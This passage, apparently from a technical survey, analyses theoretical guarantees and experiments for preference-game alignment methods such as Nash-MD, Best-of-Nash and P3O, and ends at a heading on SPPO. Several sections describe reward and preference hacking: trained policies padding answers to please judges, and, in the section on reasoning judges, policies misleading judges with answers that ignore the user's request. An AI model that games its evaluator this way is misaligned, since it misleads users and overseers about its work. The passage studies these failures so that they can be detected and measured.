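Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that Huang and colleagues' construction changes the probabilities of responses that never appear in the data, which gradient-based training might not do. Their Proposition 1 uses three possible responses, again with rewards between 0 and 1 and Bradley-Terry choices. The best response makes up more than half of the samples, but a bad response also appears once and wins its comparison by luck. Even when two rewards differ by a full point, people choose the worse response about 27 percent of the time.

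Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, with a probability of at least about 10 percent, the trained policy falls more than 0.15 short of the best policy available. This holds for DPO and IPO at any penalty strength, and for the χ² method when β is at most one third. The result is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, who assume that the reference policy generated the data, whereas Rashidinejad and Tian allow data from other sources. For IPO, the result also covers penalties so large that the policy hardly moves from the reference policy, and there the shortfall is a failure to improve rather than exploitation.

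Their Proposition 2 shows the opposite error. The reference policy is the best available, but its best response is rare in the data and loses by chance. With the same minimum probability, training makes the policy worse by more than 0.1. For IPO, the proof covers every τ up to 1, so a penalty for leaving an ideal reference policy was not enough to preserve it.

### What carries over to preference games

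The figures of 0.15 and 10 percent do not carry over to preference games, because neither construction is one. Both measure success by a true reward, and the methods Rashidinejad and Tian study learn directly from recorded pairs. A preference game first fits P̂ and then uses it to compare new responses. P̂ may correct a lucky vote by generalising from other comparisons, or it may spread the mistake to similar responses.

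The mechanism in Huang and colleagues' example also applies to the penalised equilibrium. A few unrepresentative votes can distort P̂ as easily as they can distort a reward model, and the equilibrium has the same exponential form as the KL-penalised policies in that example, with payoffs in the same range.

Huang and colleagues also prove a result about preference games, using two games that differ only in people's true preferences. The learner knows that one of the two is correct. In both, the data cover an equilibrium policy well, because that policy gives no response more than twice the probability that the reference policy does. Yet for any learning method and any amount of data, in at least one of the games some opponent beats the learned policy in an average of at least 53 percent of comparisons under P\*. Good data about the equilibrium policy's responses are not enough, because its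 guarantee also depends on how those responses fare against opponents that the data may omit. The result holds for every learning method, so no choice of τ avoids it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion under stronger assumptions, namely that P\* is among a finite set of candidate models and that the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. Because π(y)/μ(y) is limited, data from the reference are then informative about every policy that could be an equilibrium. They prove that solving the penalised game for the best-fitting P̂ comes within ε of the equilibrium under P\*, and that the number of comparisons needed grows only as 1/ε.

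However, the number of comparisons required also contains a factor of up to exp(8/τ). Ignoring ε, data coverage and the number of candidate models, it is about 95,000 at τ = 1 and about 10³⁹ at τ = 0.1. The paper's simulations used six possible responses and set τ to 1.

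## How errors in the preference model carry over to true preferences

The equilibrium guarantee does hold among people if P̂ is nearly right about every pair of responses. Suppose P̂ and P\* never differ by more than δ. Then for any policy π,

P\*(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ π) − δ ≥ ½ − δ

The first step holds because a win rate is an average over pairs, and no pair's probability changes by more than δ when people's preferences replace P̂. The second step is the equilibrium guarantee. With δ = 0.05, no policy could win more than 55 percent of its comparisons with π̂ when people judge them.

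In the carpet example δ is 0.45, because the chance that answer a beats the padded answer h is 45 percent under P̂ but 90 percent in truth. The bound then guarantees only that h wins at least 5 percent of its comparisons, and against a it actually wins 10 percent.

The proof uses only pairs in which one response comes from π̂, and only overestimates of π̂'s chances of winning weaken the guarantee. For a policy that always answers h, an error in how P̂ compares a and b would not affect the guarantee. But training selects π̂ for high win rates under P̂, so π̂ is likely to favour responses that P̂ overrates.

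### Why test accuracy does not supply δ

Nobody can measure δ directly, because it is a maximum over more pairs than anyone could list. Developers usually report accuracy instead, which is the share of test comparisons where P̂ favours the response that people chose. Accuracy ignores the size of an error. If P̂ gives a response a 51 percent chance of being preferred and the true chance is 99 percent, P̂ still favours the response that most people prefer, so the error does not lower its accuracy.

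Average accuracy can also hide large differences between types of comparison. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference model trained from LLaMA3-8B and tested on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons. The model averaged 87 percent across four categories, scoring 98.9 percent on ordinary chat, 94.8 percent on reasoning, 89.5 percent on safety and only 65.2 percent on a harder set of chat comparisons. A smaller model, built on Gemma-2B, scored 40.5 percent on the harder chat set, which is worse than guessing.

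Test pairs also come from a fixed collection, while a policy in training keeps producing new responses. The usual procedure is to fit P̂ to a fixed dataset and then solve for its equilibrium, which Ye and colleagues expect will typically lead to severe over-optimisation. A finite dataset can't give accurate estimates for every pair, and heavy optimisation pushes the policy towards responses where the estimates are unreliable.

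### Average error and coverage

Hosseini and colleagues replace δ with two other quantities. The first is the typical error on pairs of responses from the reference policy μ:

ε² = average of (P̂(y ≻ y') − P\*(y ≻ y'))², with y and y' both drawn from μ

This makes ε a root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. The other quantity is universal coverage:

C = max over π of the average of π(y)/μ(y), with y drawn from π

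The average ratio is the coverage measure from the discussion of KL penalties, and C is its largest value over all policies. A policy that always gives the rarest response reaches that maximum, so C equals 1 divided by the smallest probability in μ. A high C therefore means poor coverage.

To see how ε and C combine, let an opponent π play against π̂. Their average error is the average under μ with each pair reweighted:

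average under μ of (π(y)/μ(y)) × (π̂(y')/μ(y')) × |P̂(y ≻ y') − P\*(y ≻ y')|

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, shows that this is at most

√(coverage of π × coverage of π̂) × ε ≤ Cε

The opponent wins at most half the time under P̂, so it wins at most ½ + Cε under the true preferences P\*, where the duality gap is at most 2εC.

The paper's theorem concerns Best-of-Nash, a method that does not train the language model. It draws N responses to a prompt, compares every pair using P̂, and answers according to the equilibrium of the resulting game. The N responses might not include the opponent's best reply. Allowing for this raises the bound to 3εC, provided N is at least 4C log(2/ε).

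The reference policy used earlier for the carpet example gives a and b 49.5 percent of the time each and h 1 percent. Among sampled pairs of different answers, P̂ agrees with most people about 96 percent of the time, since h is rarely in the pair. The error ε is only about 0.06, but C is 100, so the upper bound on the gap is 3 × 0.06 × 100 = 18, even though the gap can't exceed 1.

Replacing C with the coverages of the two policies involved gives a tighter bound. Always answering h has a coverage of 100, and its strongest opponent, always answering a, has a coverage of about 2. The bound on the gap this opponent can create is then 2 × √(100 × 2) × 0.06, or about 1.7, which is still too large to rule out any possible gap. The true gap is 0.8.

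We can work out what Best-of-Nash would do in this example for different values of N:

| Responses sampled (N) | Chance of answering h | Gap under P\* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.06 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.38 |
| 1,400 | over 99.9% | 0.80 |

A few samples help, because P̂ correctly picks a over b. But h beats both other answers under P̂, so the method returns h whenever h appears at least once. The theorem requires about 1,400 samples here, far more than the 64 in most of the paper's experiments. With that many samples, h is almost certain to appear.

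The same thing can happen with reward models. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that the common method of sampling N responses and returning the one with the highest score can get worse as N grows. The loss can rise roughly as √N times the reward model's error, because more samples bring in rare responses that the model overrates.

For a real language model, C is far larger than 100. It is at least the number of possible responses, because the rarest of K responses has probability at most 1/K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses. The bound is then below 1 only if ε is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸, and Best-of-Nash would need more than 10⁴⁷ samples. The theorem is informative only when the set of possible responses is small. With five equally likely responses and ε = 0.02, it limits the gap to 0.3, so no opponent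 wins more than 65 percent of the time.

### One preference model, two possible truths

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only μ and P̂ can guarantee a gap below εC/(2√2). Their proof describes two worlds with different human preferences but the same preference model.

Suppose there are ten responses and μ gives each of them 10 percent, so C is 10. According to P̂, response 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.6, and the other nine tie with one another. P̂ is wrong about a single pair:

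| Comparison | P̂ | P\* in world A | P\* in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 beats any of 3 to 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Any two of 2 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both worlds, P̂ is off by 0.2 on one pair, so ε is about 0.028. In world A, always giving response 1 is the equilibrium. In world B, people prefer response 2 to response 1 and are indifferent between response 2 and the rest, so always giving response 2 is an equilibrium.

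A method that uses only μ and P̂ must return the same policy in both worlds. Let p be the probability that this policy gives response 1. In world A, the gap is at least 0.2 × (1 − p), because an opponent can always give response 1. In world B, it is at least 0.2 × p, because an opponent can always give response 2. For any p, one of these bounds is at least 0.1, so in one of the worlds some opponent wins at least 55 percent of the time.

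The equilibrium of P̂ sets p to 1, which leaves no gap in world A and a gap of 0.2 in world B. Setting p to ½ and spreading the rest over responses 3 to 10 would limit the gap to 0.1 in both worlds, but this policy is not an equilibrium under P̂.

More computation would not help, because the method lacks the information to tell the worlds apart. Twenty human votes on responses 1 and 2 would usually be enough.

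The upper bound of 3εC is about 8.5 times the lower bound. Together, the bounds show that the best possible guarantee worsens in proportion to both ε and C, but they don't determine its exact size. The construction behind the lower bound requires a reference policy that gives all K responses equal probability, and an ε of at most √2/(3K). The lower bound therefore never exceeds 1/6, which corresponds to an opponent who wins 58 percent of the time. The lower bound doesn't apply to the carpet example, where the reference probabilities are unequal.

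### The comparison with reward models

Hosseini and colleagues contrast their result with the one for reward models, where the best achievable guarantee is proportional to ε times the square root of coverage. That guarantee depends only on the coverage of one comparison policy, rather than the maximum over all policies. They conclude that the problem is fundamentally harder with general preferences than with rewards.

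The square root arises because a reward model scores one response at a time, while a preference model compares two, and a pair of rare responses is much rarer than either response alone. Suppose a reward model has root-mean-square error ε and is wrong only about a response that μ gives once in 100 samples. Its error on that response can be as large as 10ε. If a preference model with the same root-mean-square error is wrong only about a pair of different responses that are each this rare, its error can be as large as 71ε, because μ produces that pair only once in 5,000 draws of two responses.

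This is a disadvantage of comparing pairs, but the two results don't measure the same thing. Huang and colleagues measure how much true reward a method loses relative to one chosen policy, while the duality gap covers every opponent. Their ε is an error in reward, while the ε in the other result is an error in probability, so equal values needn't mean equally good models. They also assume that a true reward exists, which a cycle in people's preferences would rule out.

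The favourable rate for rewards also comes from a particular method, which adds a χ² penalty and needs a setting that depends on the unknown error and coverage. Simply returning the highest-scoring response does not achieve this rate in general. Its error term is ε to the power of ⅔, which is larger than ε when ε is small. A developer who uses a reward model in this ordinary way therefore doesn't get the guarantee used in the comparison.

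The lower bound for preference games also can't show that the guarantee must depend on the coverage of all policies instead of one. In its construction, μ gives every response the same probability, so any policy that always gives the same response has a coverage of K, which is also the universal coverage. The example still supports the claim about proportionality, but the evidence that opponents matter comes from earlier research on games.

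### Which comparisons the data must contain

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) asked what a fixed record of past play must contain before any method can learn an equilibrium from it. They found that the record must show each equilibrium strategy against everything the other player could do, and that a record of only the two equilibrium strategies against each other is not enough. This condition is called unilateral coverage because only one player departs from the equilibrium at a time.

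Their proof uses a game with two moves for each player. One player picks a row and wants a high payoff, and the other picks a column and wants a low one:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The record contains as many plays as we like of three cells, but none of Bottom against Left. If the payoff in that cell is 0, the equilibrium is Top against Left. If it is 1, the equilibrium is Bottom against Right. Either way, the record contains the equilibrium and lacks only one departure from it. Yet no method can guarantee a duality gap below 0.25 in both games. Cui and Du also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient, using a pessimistic method whose gap shrinks as the record grows.

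In a preference game, unilateral coverage means that the data include comparisons of the equilibrium policy's responses with every response an opponent might give. In the carpet example, the equilibrium under people's preferences is always to answer a, so coverage requires comparisons of a with b and a with h, but doesn't require any of b with h.

To check this, suppose that developers collect enough votes to correct one of P̂'s two errors. If they correct the comparison between a and h, then a beats both other answers and becomes the only equilibrium, although P̂ still wrongly prefers h to b. If they instead correct the comparison between b and h, P̂ has a cycle in which a beats b, b beats h, and h beats a. The equilibrium then gives h 36 percent of the time, down from 100 percent but still far too often.

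If there are 1,000 possible responses and people prefer one of them to all the others, unilateral coverage requires only the 999 comparisons that include that response, out of 499,500 possible pairs. Developers don't know in advance which response that is, so they can't pick out those 999 pairs, and language models have far more than 1,000 possible responses.

Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee for preference games that depends on a similar coverage condition, then argue that language data probably don't meet it. They cite an earlier RLHF run in which the trained policy's responses were, on average, over exp(25) (about 70 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the original one. They also consider using Gemma-7B to write the responses for training Gemma-2B, and measure an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two models. Coverage is always at least the exponential of the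 KL divergence, so in this case it is at least about 10¹⁹⁸.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, reach the same conclusion with a simpler example. In it, people always prefer the first of three responses to the second, and the data contain no comparison with the third. No policy can satisfy unilateral coverage, because any policy might face an opponent that gives the third response. Gupta and colleagues expect preference data to cover only a "tiny sliver" of what a language model could write, and they offer a guarantee only against opponents that the data cover well.

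Ratios of exact probabilities may overstate the problem, because they treat two wordings of the same advice as unrelated responses, while a neural network can apply what it learns from one to the other. The coverage condition of Ye and colleagues allows for this. It depends on how far candidate preference models that agree on the training data can disagree on new pairs, so it can hold even when the probability ratios are enormous. But nobody knows how closely the candidates agree on a new kind of response.

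### Do preference models depend less on their data?

Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model depends on the distribution of responses used to train it, whereas a preference model "essentially does not". This is a reason to expect gaps in the data to affect preference models less than reward models. If they are right, developers could keep one preference model through several rounds of training and add new comparisons to it, but would have to relearn a reward model in each round.

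With unlimited data and the best possible fit, a preference model's estimate for any pair in the data is the share of people who prefer the first response, however often the pair appears. Bradley-Terry scores have to fit all the pairs together, so frequent pairs influence the scores more than rare ones.

In the earlier cycle, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the data compare only A with B and B with C, the reward model's best-fitting scores rank A first and C last, and the model predicts that 80 percent of people prefer A to C, when only 33 percent do. If the data compare only B with C and C with A, the ranking becomes B, C, A. A preference model gets the recorded pairs right in both cases.

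For the missing pair, however, the data do not determine the preference model's estimate at all. Munos and colleagues state that the proof covers only pairs that the policies behind the data could produce. They also concede that with limited data or an imperfect model, the quality of an estimate depends on how much data there is nearby, and they argue for the KL penalty on the same grounds.

Limited data cause errors even for pairs that the reference policy can produce. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from μ in the carpet example, about 490 compare a with b and only 10 compare a with h. With one vote on each pair, the typical sampling error is about 2 percentage points for the first comparison and 10 for the second.

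A reward model can even be less sensitive to missing data than a preference model. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a to b, 80 percent prefer b to h, and 90 percent prefer a to h, but the data contain many votes on the first two pairs and none on the third. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these votes correctly predict that 90 percent prefer a to h. A preference model that does not assume such scores could fit the same votes and predict anything for a against h. The Bradley-Terry assumption helps when preferences roughly follow a ranking and hurts when they form a cycle.

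Some experimental evidence supports Munos and colleagues. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model on the same comparisons, starting both from the same model, and did this with Gemma-2B and LLaMA3-8B. The training data contained little mathematics or code, so they treat RewardBench's reasoning questions as a test outside the training distribution. The preference model was more accurate on those questions, scoring 80.7 percent to the reward model's 74.2 with Gemma-2B, and 94.8 percent to its 87.8 with LLaMA3-8B. The result is more impressive because they had tuned the training settings mainly for the reward model.

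Those gains suggest that preference models can generalise better to some unfamiliar comparisons, but they don't measure how large the errors are on responses that a policy finds by training against the model. The preference model also had no advantage on the harder chat comparisons, where it scored 40.5 percent and the Gemma-2B reward model scored 40.8, so switching to pairwise comparison did not correct whatever caused the errors there.

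## Experiments that score the trained policy with a separate judge

To measure P̂'s errors on the responses that a policy learns to give when trained against P̂, researchers have to train the policy and then score its responses with something other than P̂.

A good experiment saves copies of the policy as it trains against P̂. Every copy answers the same held-out prompts, and P̂ compares the answers with those of the reference policy. A second judge, J, which was not used in training, makes the same comparisons. If the win rate under P̂ keeps rising while the win rate under J stalls or falls, the later gains came from responses on which P̂ and J disagree. The intermediate copies matter because a single score at the end can't distinguish a policy that improved for 5,000 steps and then got worse for 15,000 from one that never improved much.

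Even this design measures only part of what we want to know:

(win rate under P̂ − win rate among people) = (win rate under P̂ − win rate under J) + (win rate under J − win rate among people)

The experiment measures the first term on the right but not the second. In the carpet example, the policy that always answers h beats a 55 percent of the time under P̂ and 10 percent of the time when people judge. Suppose J also overrates padding and gives h a 52 percent win rate against a. The experiment then measures a gap of 3 points, while the true gap is 45, because the other 42 points are J's error.

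### The first results, from 2023

In the paper that introduced Nash learning, Munos and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using a preference model with 3 billion parameters. They also trained an ordinary RLHF policy against a reward model. Each policy trained for 10,000 steps. They then used PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, as a separate judge to compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies.

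The paper's appendix gives the same comparisons under the preference model used in training, so we can compare its scores with the separate judge's. The mixture setting is the weight of the reference policy in the opponent that Nash-MD plays against.

| Policy | Win rate against RLHF under P̂ | Win rate against RLHF under PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (mixture 0) | 74% | 49% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.125 | 77% | 60% |
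| Nash-MD, mixture 0.25 | 75% | 52% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.375 | 74% | 56% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.5 | 66% | 50% |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.75 | 34% | 28% |
| Best response to the reference (mixture 1) | 17% | 15% |

Self-play's large lead over RLHF under P̂ disappeared under PaLM 2. The best Nash-MD policy still beat RLHF, but its win rate fell from 77% under P̂ to 60% under PaLM 2. Some of this drop is unsurprising, since the game policies had trained against P̂ and the RLHF policy had not. Still, a developer who relied on P̂ would have greatly overestimated the game policies' advantage over RLHF.

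Munos and colleagues label the figures under P̂ as including the KL penalty, so a policy that had moved further from the reference would look worse in that column. The penalty alone could account for self-play's 25-point drop only if the RLHF policy's KL exceeded the self-play policy's by more than 30. Random error in PaLM 2's verdicts is a less likely explanation, because it would pull every win rate towards one half, whereas the 34 percent in the table moved away from one half.

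Every trained policy still beat the reference policy at least 94 percent of the time when PaLM 2 was the judge, and the same Nash-MD policy came first under both judges.

Munos and colleagues suspected "preference hacking" in the policy trained only against the fixed reference, because it did badly against the other policies. Poor optimisation seems more likely, since a policy that exploits P̂ should score well under P̂ and badly under the separate judge, but this one did badly under both. It even had the lowest win rate against the reference under P̂, 93 percent, although it was trained to beat the reference.

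Munos and colleagues also cautioned that they did not intend the experiment to show that one method was better than another. The game policies and the RLHF policy depended on different learned models, and a fair comparison would have to account for the quality of those models. They had not carefully tuned each method's settings, and they thought a proper test would need a larger evaluation. The results cover only the end of training, so they can't show whether any policy had been better earlier.

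### Summaries that stop improving

Gupta and colleagues came closer to the full design in March 2025. They scored several methods throughout training with both the training judge and a separate judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They showed Gemini each pair of responses in both orders.

Their first task was again to summarise Reddit posts. The policy had 770 million parameters, and the preference and reward models had 3 billion each. The second task was to continue conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, and all three models had 8 billion parameters.

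For the preference game, these experiments used Nash-EMA, a method from the original Nash learning paper. It trains the policy against a copy whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. Gupta and colleagues compared it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises a reward model's score, and with DPO. They also tested two pessimistic methods of their own. P3O lets the preference model shift against the policy during training, within limits that depend on the data, and PRPO does the same with a reward model.

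Under the training judges, every method kept improving, and REINFORCE seemed to do better than the pessimistic methods. The ranking changed when Gemini was the judge. On summaries, P3O and PRPO reached the highest scores and did not decline with further training. Nash-EMA and REINFORCE levelled off at lower scores, and DPO got substantially worse as training went on.

The clearest case of exploitation came from REINFORCE with a weak KL penalty. Its win rate under the reward model stayed close to 100 percent while its win rate under Gemini fell steadily. For Nash-EMA, Gupta and colleagues describe a plateau at its best penalty strength, which is weaker evidence because the policy could have been exploiting P̂ or could just have stopped finding better summaries.

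Summary length, which is easy to measure without a judge, helps to decide between these explanations. Nash-EMA, REINFORCE and DPO all wrote summaries clearly longer than those in the dataset, whereas P3O and PRPO settled at the average length of the summaries people had preferred. This suggests that at least some of Nash-EMA's gains under P̂ came from padding.

Gemini's preference for the shorter summaries is harder to interpret because its instructions described an expert rater "who prefers very short and high quality summaries", which gave an advantage to methods that produced short summaries. It is unknown how much of P3O's lead would remain without that wording.

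The head-to-head results from Gupta and colleagues show how much the outcome depended on the task:

| Opponent | Nash-EMA, summaries | P3O, summaries | Nash-EMA, helpfulness | P3O, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53% | 65% | 80% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 51% | 63% | 71% | 54% |
| PRPO | 42% | 53% | 76% | 59% |
| Nash-EMA | – | 66% | – | 33% |
| P3O | 34% | – | 67% | – |

Each figure is the share of comparisons that Gemini judged the column's method to have won. Nash-EMA lost to both pessimistic methods on summaries but beat every other method on helpfulness, including P3O by two to one.

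These results come from the saved copy of each policy that Gemini scored highest. Gemini's scores were also used to choose the penalty strength for DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA, from a range between 0.00001 and 10 on the summarisation task. The comparison therefore favours methods that get worse with training. A developer who watched only P̂ would have seen the score still rising and kept training. Gemini was also no longer a fully separate judge, because selecting by its scores favours policies that it happens to overrate. A third judge for the final comparison would have avoided this.

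### A judge that also likes long answers

Nash-EMA's success on helpfulness is weaker evidence for the game than it first appears, because its answers were about 40 to 50 percent longer than those of P3O and PRPO, and more than half of them were lists. REINFORCE's answers were similar in length to Nash-EMA's, and nearly all of them were lists. The pessimistic methods stayed closer to the dataset in both length and use of lists.

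One of the published samples shows the effect. A user asks about the world's biggest lake, receives a link to a photo, and thanks the assistant. P3O replies with a short "you're welcome", while the Nash-EMA policy replies with a paragraph on the Caspian Sea, including its area, depth and coastline. Gupta and colleagues picked their samples to illustrate differences in style, so this one doesn't show how common such replies were.

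For this task, Gupta and colleagues first told Gemini to judge only which response was more helpful. They then had it compare the same responses again, with instructions to prefer answers that were helpful but "not overly verbose". P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA under the second instructions, and came out ahead.

They attribute the first result to a bias toward long answers, which Gemini shared with the training preference model. This explanation fits the reversal, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar bias across many reward models and language-model judges. But the second set of instructions could have introduced a bias against long answers. We would need human votes to decide which verdict is closer to P\*, and the experiment had none.

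Length doesn't explain all of the results, either. Nash-EMA beat REINFORCE on helpfulness 71 percent of the time, although both produced long answers. In the published samples, REINFORCE's answers often open with phrases like "You are correct" when the user has only asked a question. Training on the game may have avoided some of the bad habits that training on the reward model produced, though not excessive length.

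### Distance from the reference is a poor warning sign

The summarisation experiment gives a reason to doubt that developers can measure exploitation by KL distance from the reference policy instead of using a second judge. In their main text, Gupta and colleagues report that REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than the pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO, although REINFORCE wrote overlong summaries and the other two did not. They conclude that the pessimistic methods had moved a long way in directions other than length.

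The caption to their plot gives the opposite order, with the pessimistic methods closer to the reference, so this result needs checking. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports the general point. It describes a high-quality policy with a large KL divergence from the reference, which a strong KL penalty would have ruled out. The policy was trained without a KL penalty, against a reward model adjusted to give cautious scores.

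The settings in the Gupta experiments support the same point less directly. On summaries, REINFORCE did best with a KL penalty strength of 0.1, and DPO with 1. P3O and PRPO used 0.00001, which is almost no penalty, and did not get worse with longer training, so something other than the KL penalty was keeping them from padding their summaries.

### What favours preference models

P3O and PRPO are nearly the same method, except that P3O uses a preference model and PRPO uses a reward model. When the two were compared directly, P3O won 53 percent of the comparisons on summaries and 59 percent on helpfulness. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that general preference models have an advantage.

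It is reasonable evidence for that claim, though the first margin is small. It is much weaker evidence that a game resists exploitation, because both methods include pessimism. Nash-EMA and REINFORCE are a better comparison for that question because neither includes it. Nash-EMA beat REINFORCE on 51 percent of summaries, close to a tie, and both methods made the summaries too long, so moving from a reward model to a preference game did not remove the flaw on that task.

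Nash-EMA may also be one of the weaker methods for solving preference games. In the 2023 experiments, with PaLM 2 as the judge, its versions won between 32 and 51 percent of comparisons with RLHF, while Nash-MD won between 50 and 60 percent at mixture settings from 0.125 to 0.5. Gupta and colleagues did not test Nash-MD, which might have done better against REINFORCE but would still have trained against the same fixed P̂.

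Hosseini and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model. They trained a reward model and a preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter language model, on the same comparisons, and used each to select from 128 responses to a prompt. With the reward model, they returned the highest-scoring response. With the preference model, they used Best-of-Nash, which solves for an equilibrium among the sampled responses. The separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each selected response with the one people had preferred in the dataset.

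A randomly chosen response won 47 percent of the time, counting a draw as half a win. Selecting responses with the reward model raised this to 64 percent, and Best-of-Nash raised it to 68 percent. This comparison is fairer than the one from 2023 because the training data were identical. But the paper's usual test has 100 prompts, and at that size the 4-point gap between the two methods equals four extra wins.

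### Whether 64 samples are enough to reveal exploitation

Best-of-Nash also produced the most encouraging results for preference games. On Reddit summaries, its win rate rose steadily from 62.9 percent with one sample to 73.5 percent with 64. It also rose from 44.1 to 68.8 percent on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9 to 48.8 percent on UltraFeedback. The prompt told DeepSeek not to let length affect its decision, and a response counted as a win only if DeepSeek preferred it in both presentation orders.

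The absence of a downturn is only weak evidence against rare flaws, because Best-of-Nash can return only responses that appear among its samples. With N samples, a response's probability can be at most N times what it was under the reference policy. In the carpet example, 64 samples were enough to raise h from 1 to 47 percent of the output, so the experiment could have revealed a common flaw. But a flaw that appears once in 10,000 responses could reach at most 0.6 percent, which is less than one expected response across 100 prompts.

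The RLHF run that Ye and colleagues cite made its responses, on average, billions of times as likely as they were under the original policy. A flaw too rare to matter among 64 samples could dominate after that much training.

Hosseini and colleagues got similar win rates on summaries when they replaced their preference model with PairRM, which is about 20 times smaller. This is another hint that selection was too mild to test P̂'s weaknesses, since we would expect the larger model to do better if the policy had been reaching responses that only a good preference model could judge. With 100 prompts, though, a difference of several points could easily go unnoticed.

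The game itself also contributed little to the results. Hosseini and colleagues compared Best-of-Nash with Borda, a simpler rule that returns the response with the highest average win rate against the other samples. Borda scored 72.5, 67.9 and 45.7 percent on the three datasets, between 0.9 and 3.1 points lower than Best-of-Nash. The gap was small because in about 74 percent of the sets of 64 samples they checked, one response beat every other under P̂, as h does in the carpet example, and both methods returned it.

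They also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with Nash-MD for one pass through the HelpSteer2 data. Its win rate rose from 34.2 to about 41 percent, mostly because losses became draws. Best-of-Nash reached 50.5 percent with the same starting model and P̂. The trained policy showed no obvious harm, but the run was short and the comparison covers only its end. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their methods may inherit P̂'s biases on prompts unlike those in its training data.

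### When both judges share a weakness

Gemini's preference for long answers was fairly easy to discover because length can be measured directly. Other shared weaknesses may be harder to detect.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied a case where a separate judge gave the wrong answer. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human preferences. Its scores for responses to a wide range of prompts provided about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges, which were then used to train the policies. None of the experiments was a preference game, and most used scores for single responses, but they also trained the policies with one judge and scored them with another.

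Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. After training, the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed test set, but they had very different effects on the policies. With judges that scored immediately, the training score rose while the score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. With judges that reasoned first, both scores rose.

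When the researchers read the responses behind the second result, they found that the policies had learned to persuade the judges with misleading answers that didn't do what the user had asked. Such answers make the result look like success under the design described at the start. The judge's instructions already included a rule against them because they had appeared in early runs.

GPT-4.1 had the same weakness as gpt-oss-120b, the model whose written reasoning the smaller judges had learned to imitate. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, but on a public benchmark where it is the judge, one of these policies, with 8 billion parameters, won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A judge can therefore make the same mistake as P̂ even if it is separate, larger and from another model family. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained with judges that compared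 pairs of responses, they again got a policy that beat leading models on this benchmark, so comparing pairs did not remove the problem.

This is a reason not to treat a high score from Gemini, PaLM 2 or DeepSeek as proof that a policy has improved. A low score is more informative. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the separate judge's score falls, at least one of them is scoring the new responses incorrectly, and training has favoured responses that the training judge scores highly.

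Some tasks can be checked without a model. *G3PO* (2026) describes experiments in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. The policies received one reward for correct answers and another from a learned model that scored the reasoning. When training ran three times as long as usual, the learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 under GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points and responses became 2.4 times as long. With the paper's own method, which never lets the learned score rank a wrong answer above a right one, the learned score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points.

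The fall in accuracy is small, but it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Rewarding correct answers also didn't prevent the policies from exploiting the learned score. Summaries and advice have no answer key, so the equivalent check is to ask people. With 400 independent votes on fresh pairs of responses, the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap like the 25 points self-play lost in 2023. Munos and colleagues acknowledged that human votes would have been ideal, but they used language models to judge the final responses, as did Gupta and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues.

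## What benchmark results of self-play training show

Most published evidence on preference games comes from benchmark comparisons of training methods. This evidence bears only indirectly on exploitation, because a benchmark score alone does not show whether a policy gained from P̂'s errors. But the same papers report how much answer length grew between training rounds and how much of the score gain remains after correcting for length.

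### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

The papers below all use AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a policy answers 805 prompts and a judge model, usually a version of GPT-4, compares each answer with one written by GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. Because a policy can raise this rate by writing longer answers, researchers also report a length-controlled win rate, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes as an estimate of how often the policy would win if both answers had the same length.

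*RainbowPO* (2024) explains how to calculate the length-controlled win rate. A logistic regression predicts the judge's verdict from the prompt, the policy and the difference in length. The length-controlled rate is the average of its predictions with that difference set to zero. If the regression puts the log-odds of a win at 0.4, and all of that comes from extra length, the raw win rate is 60 percent and the length-controlled rate is 50 percent.

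The correction raises the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. But the regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If longer answers win because they include a step that shorter ones omit, the regression attributes some of that real improvement to length and removes it from the score.

### SPPO over three rounds

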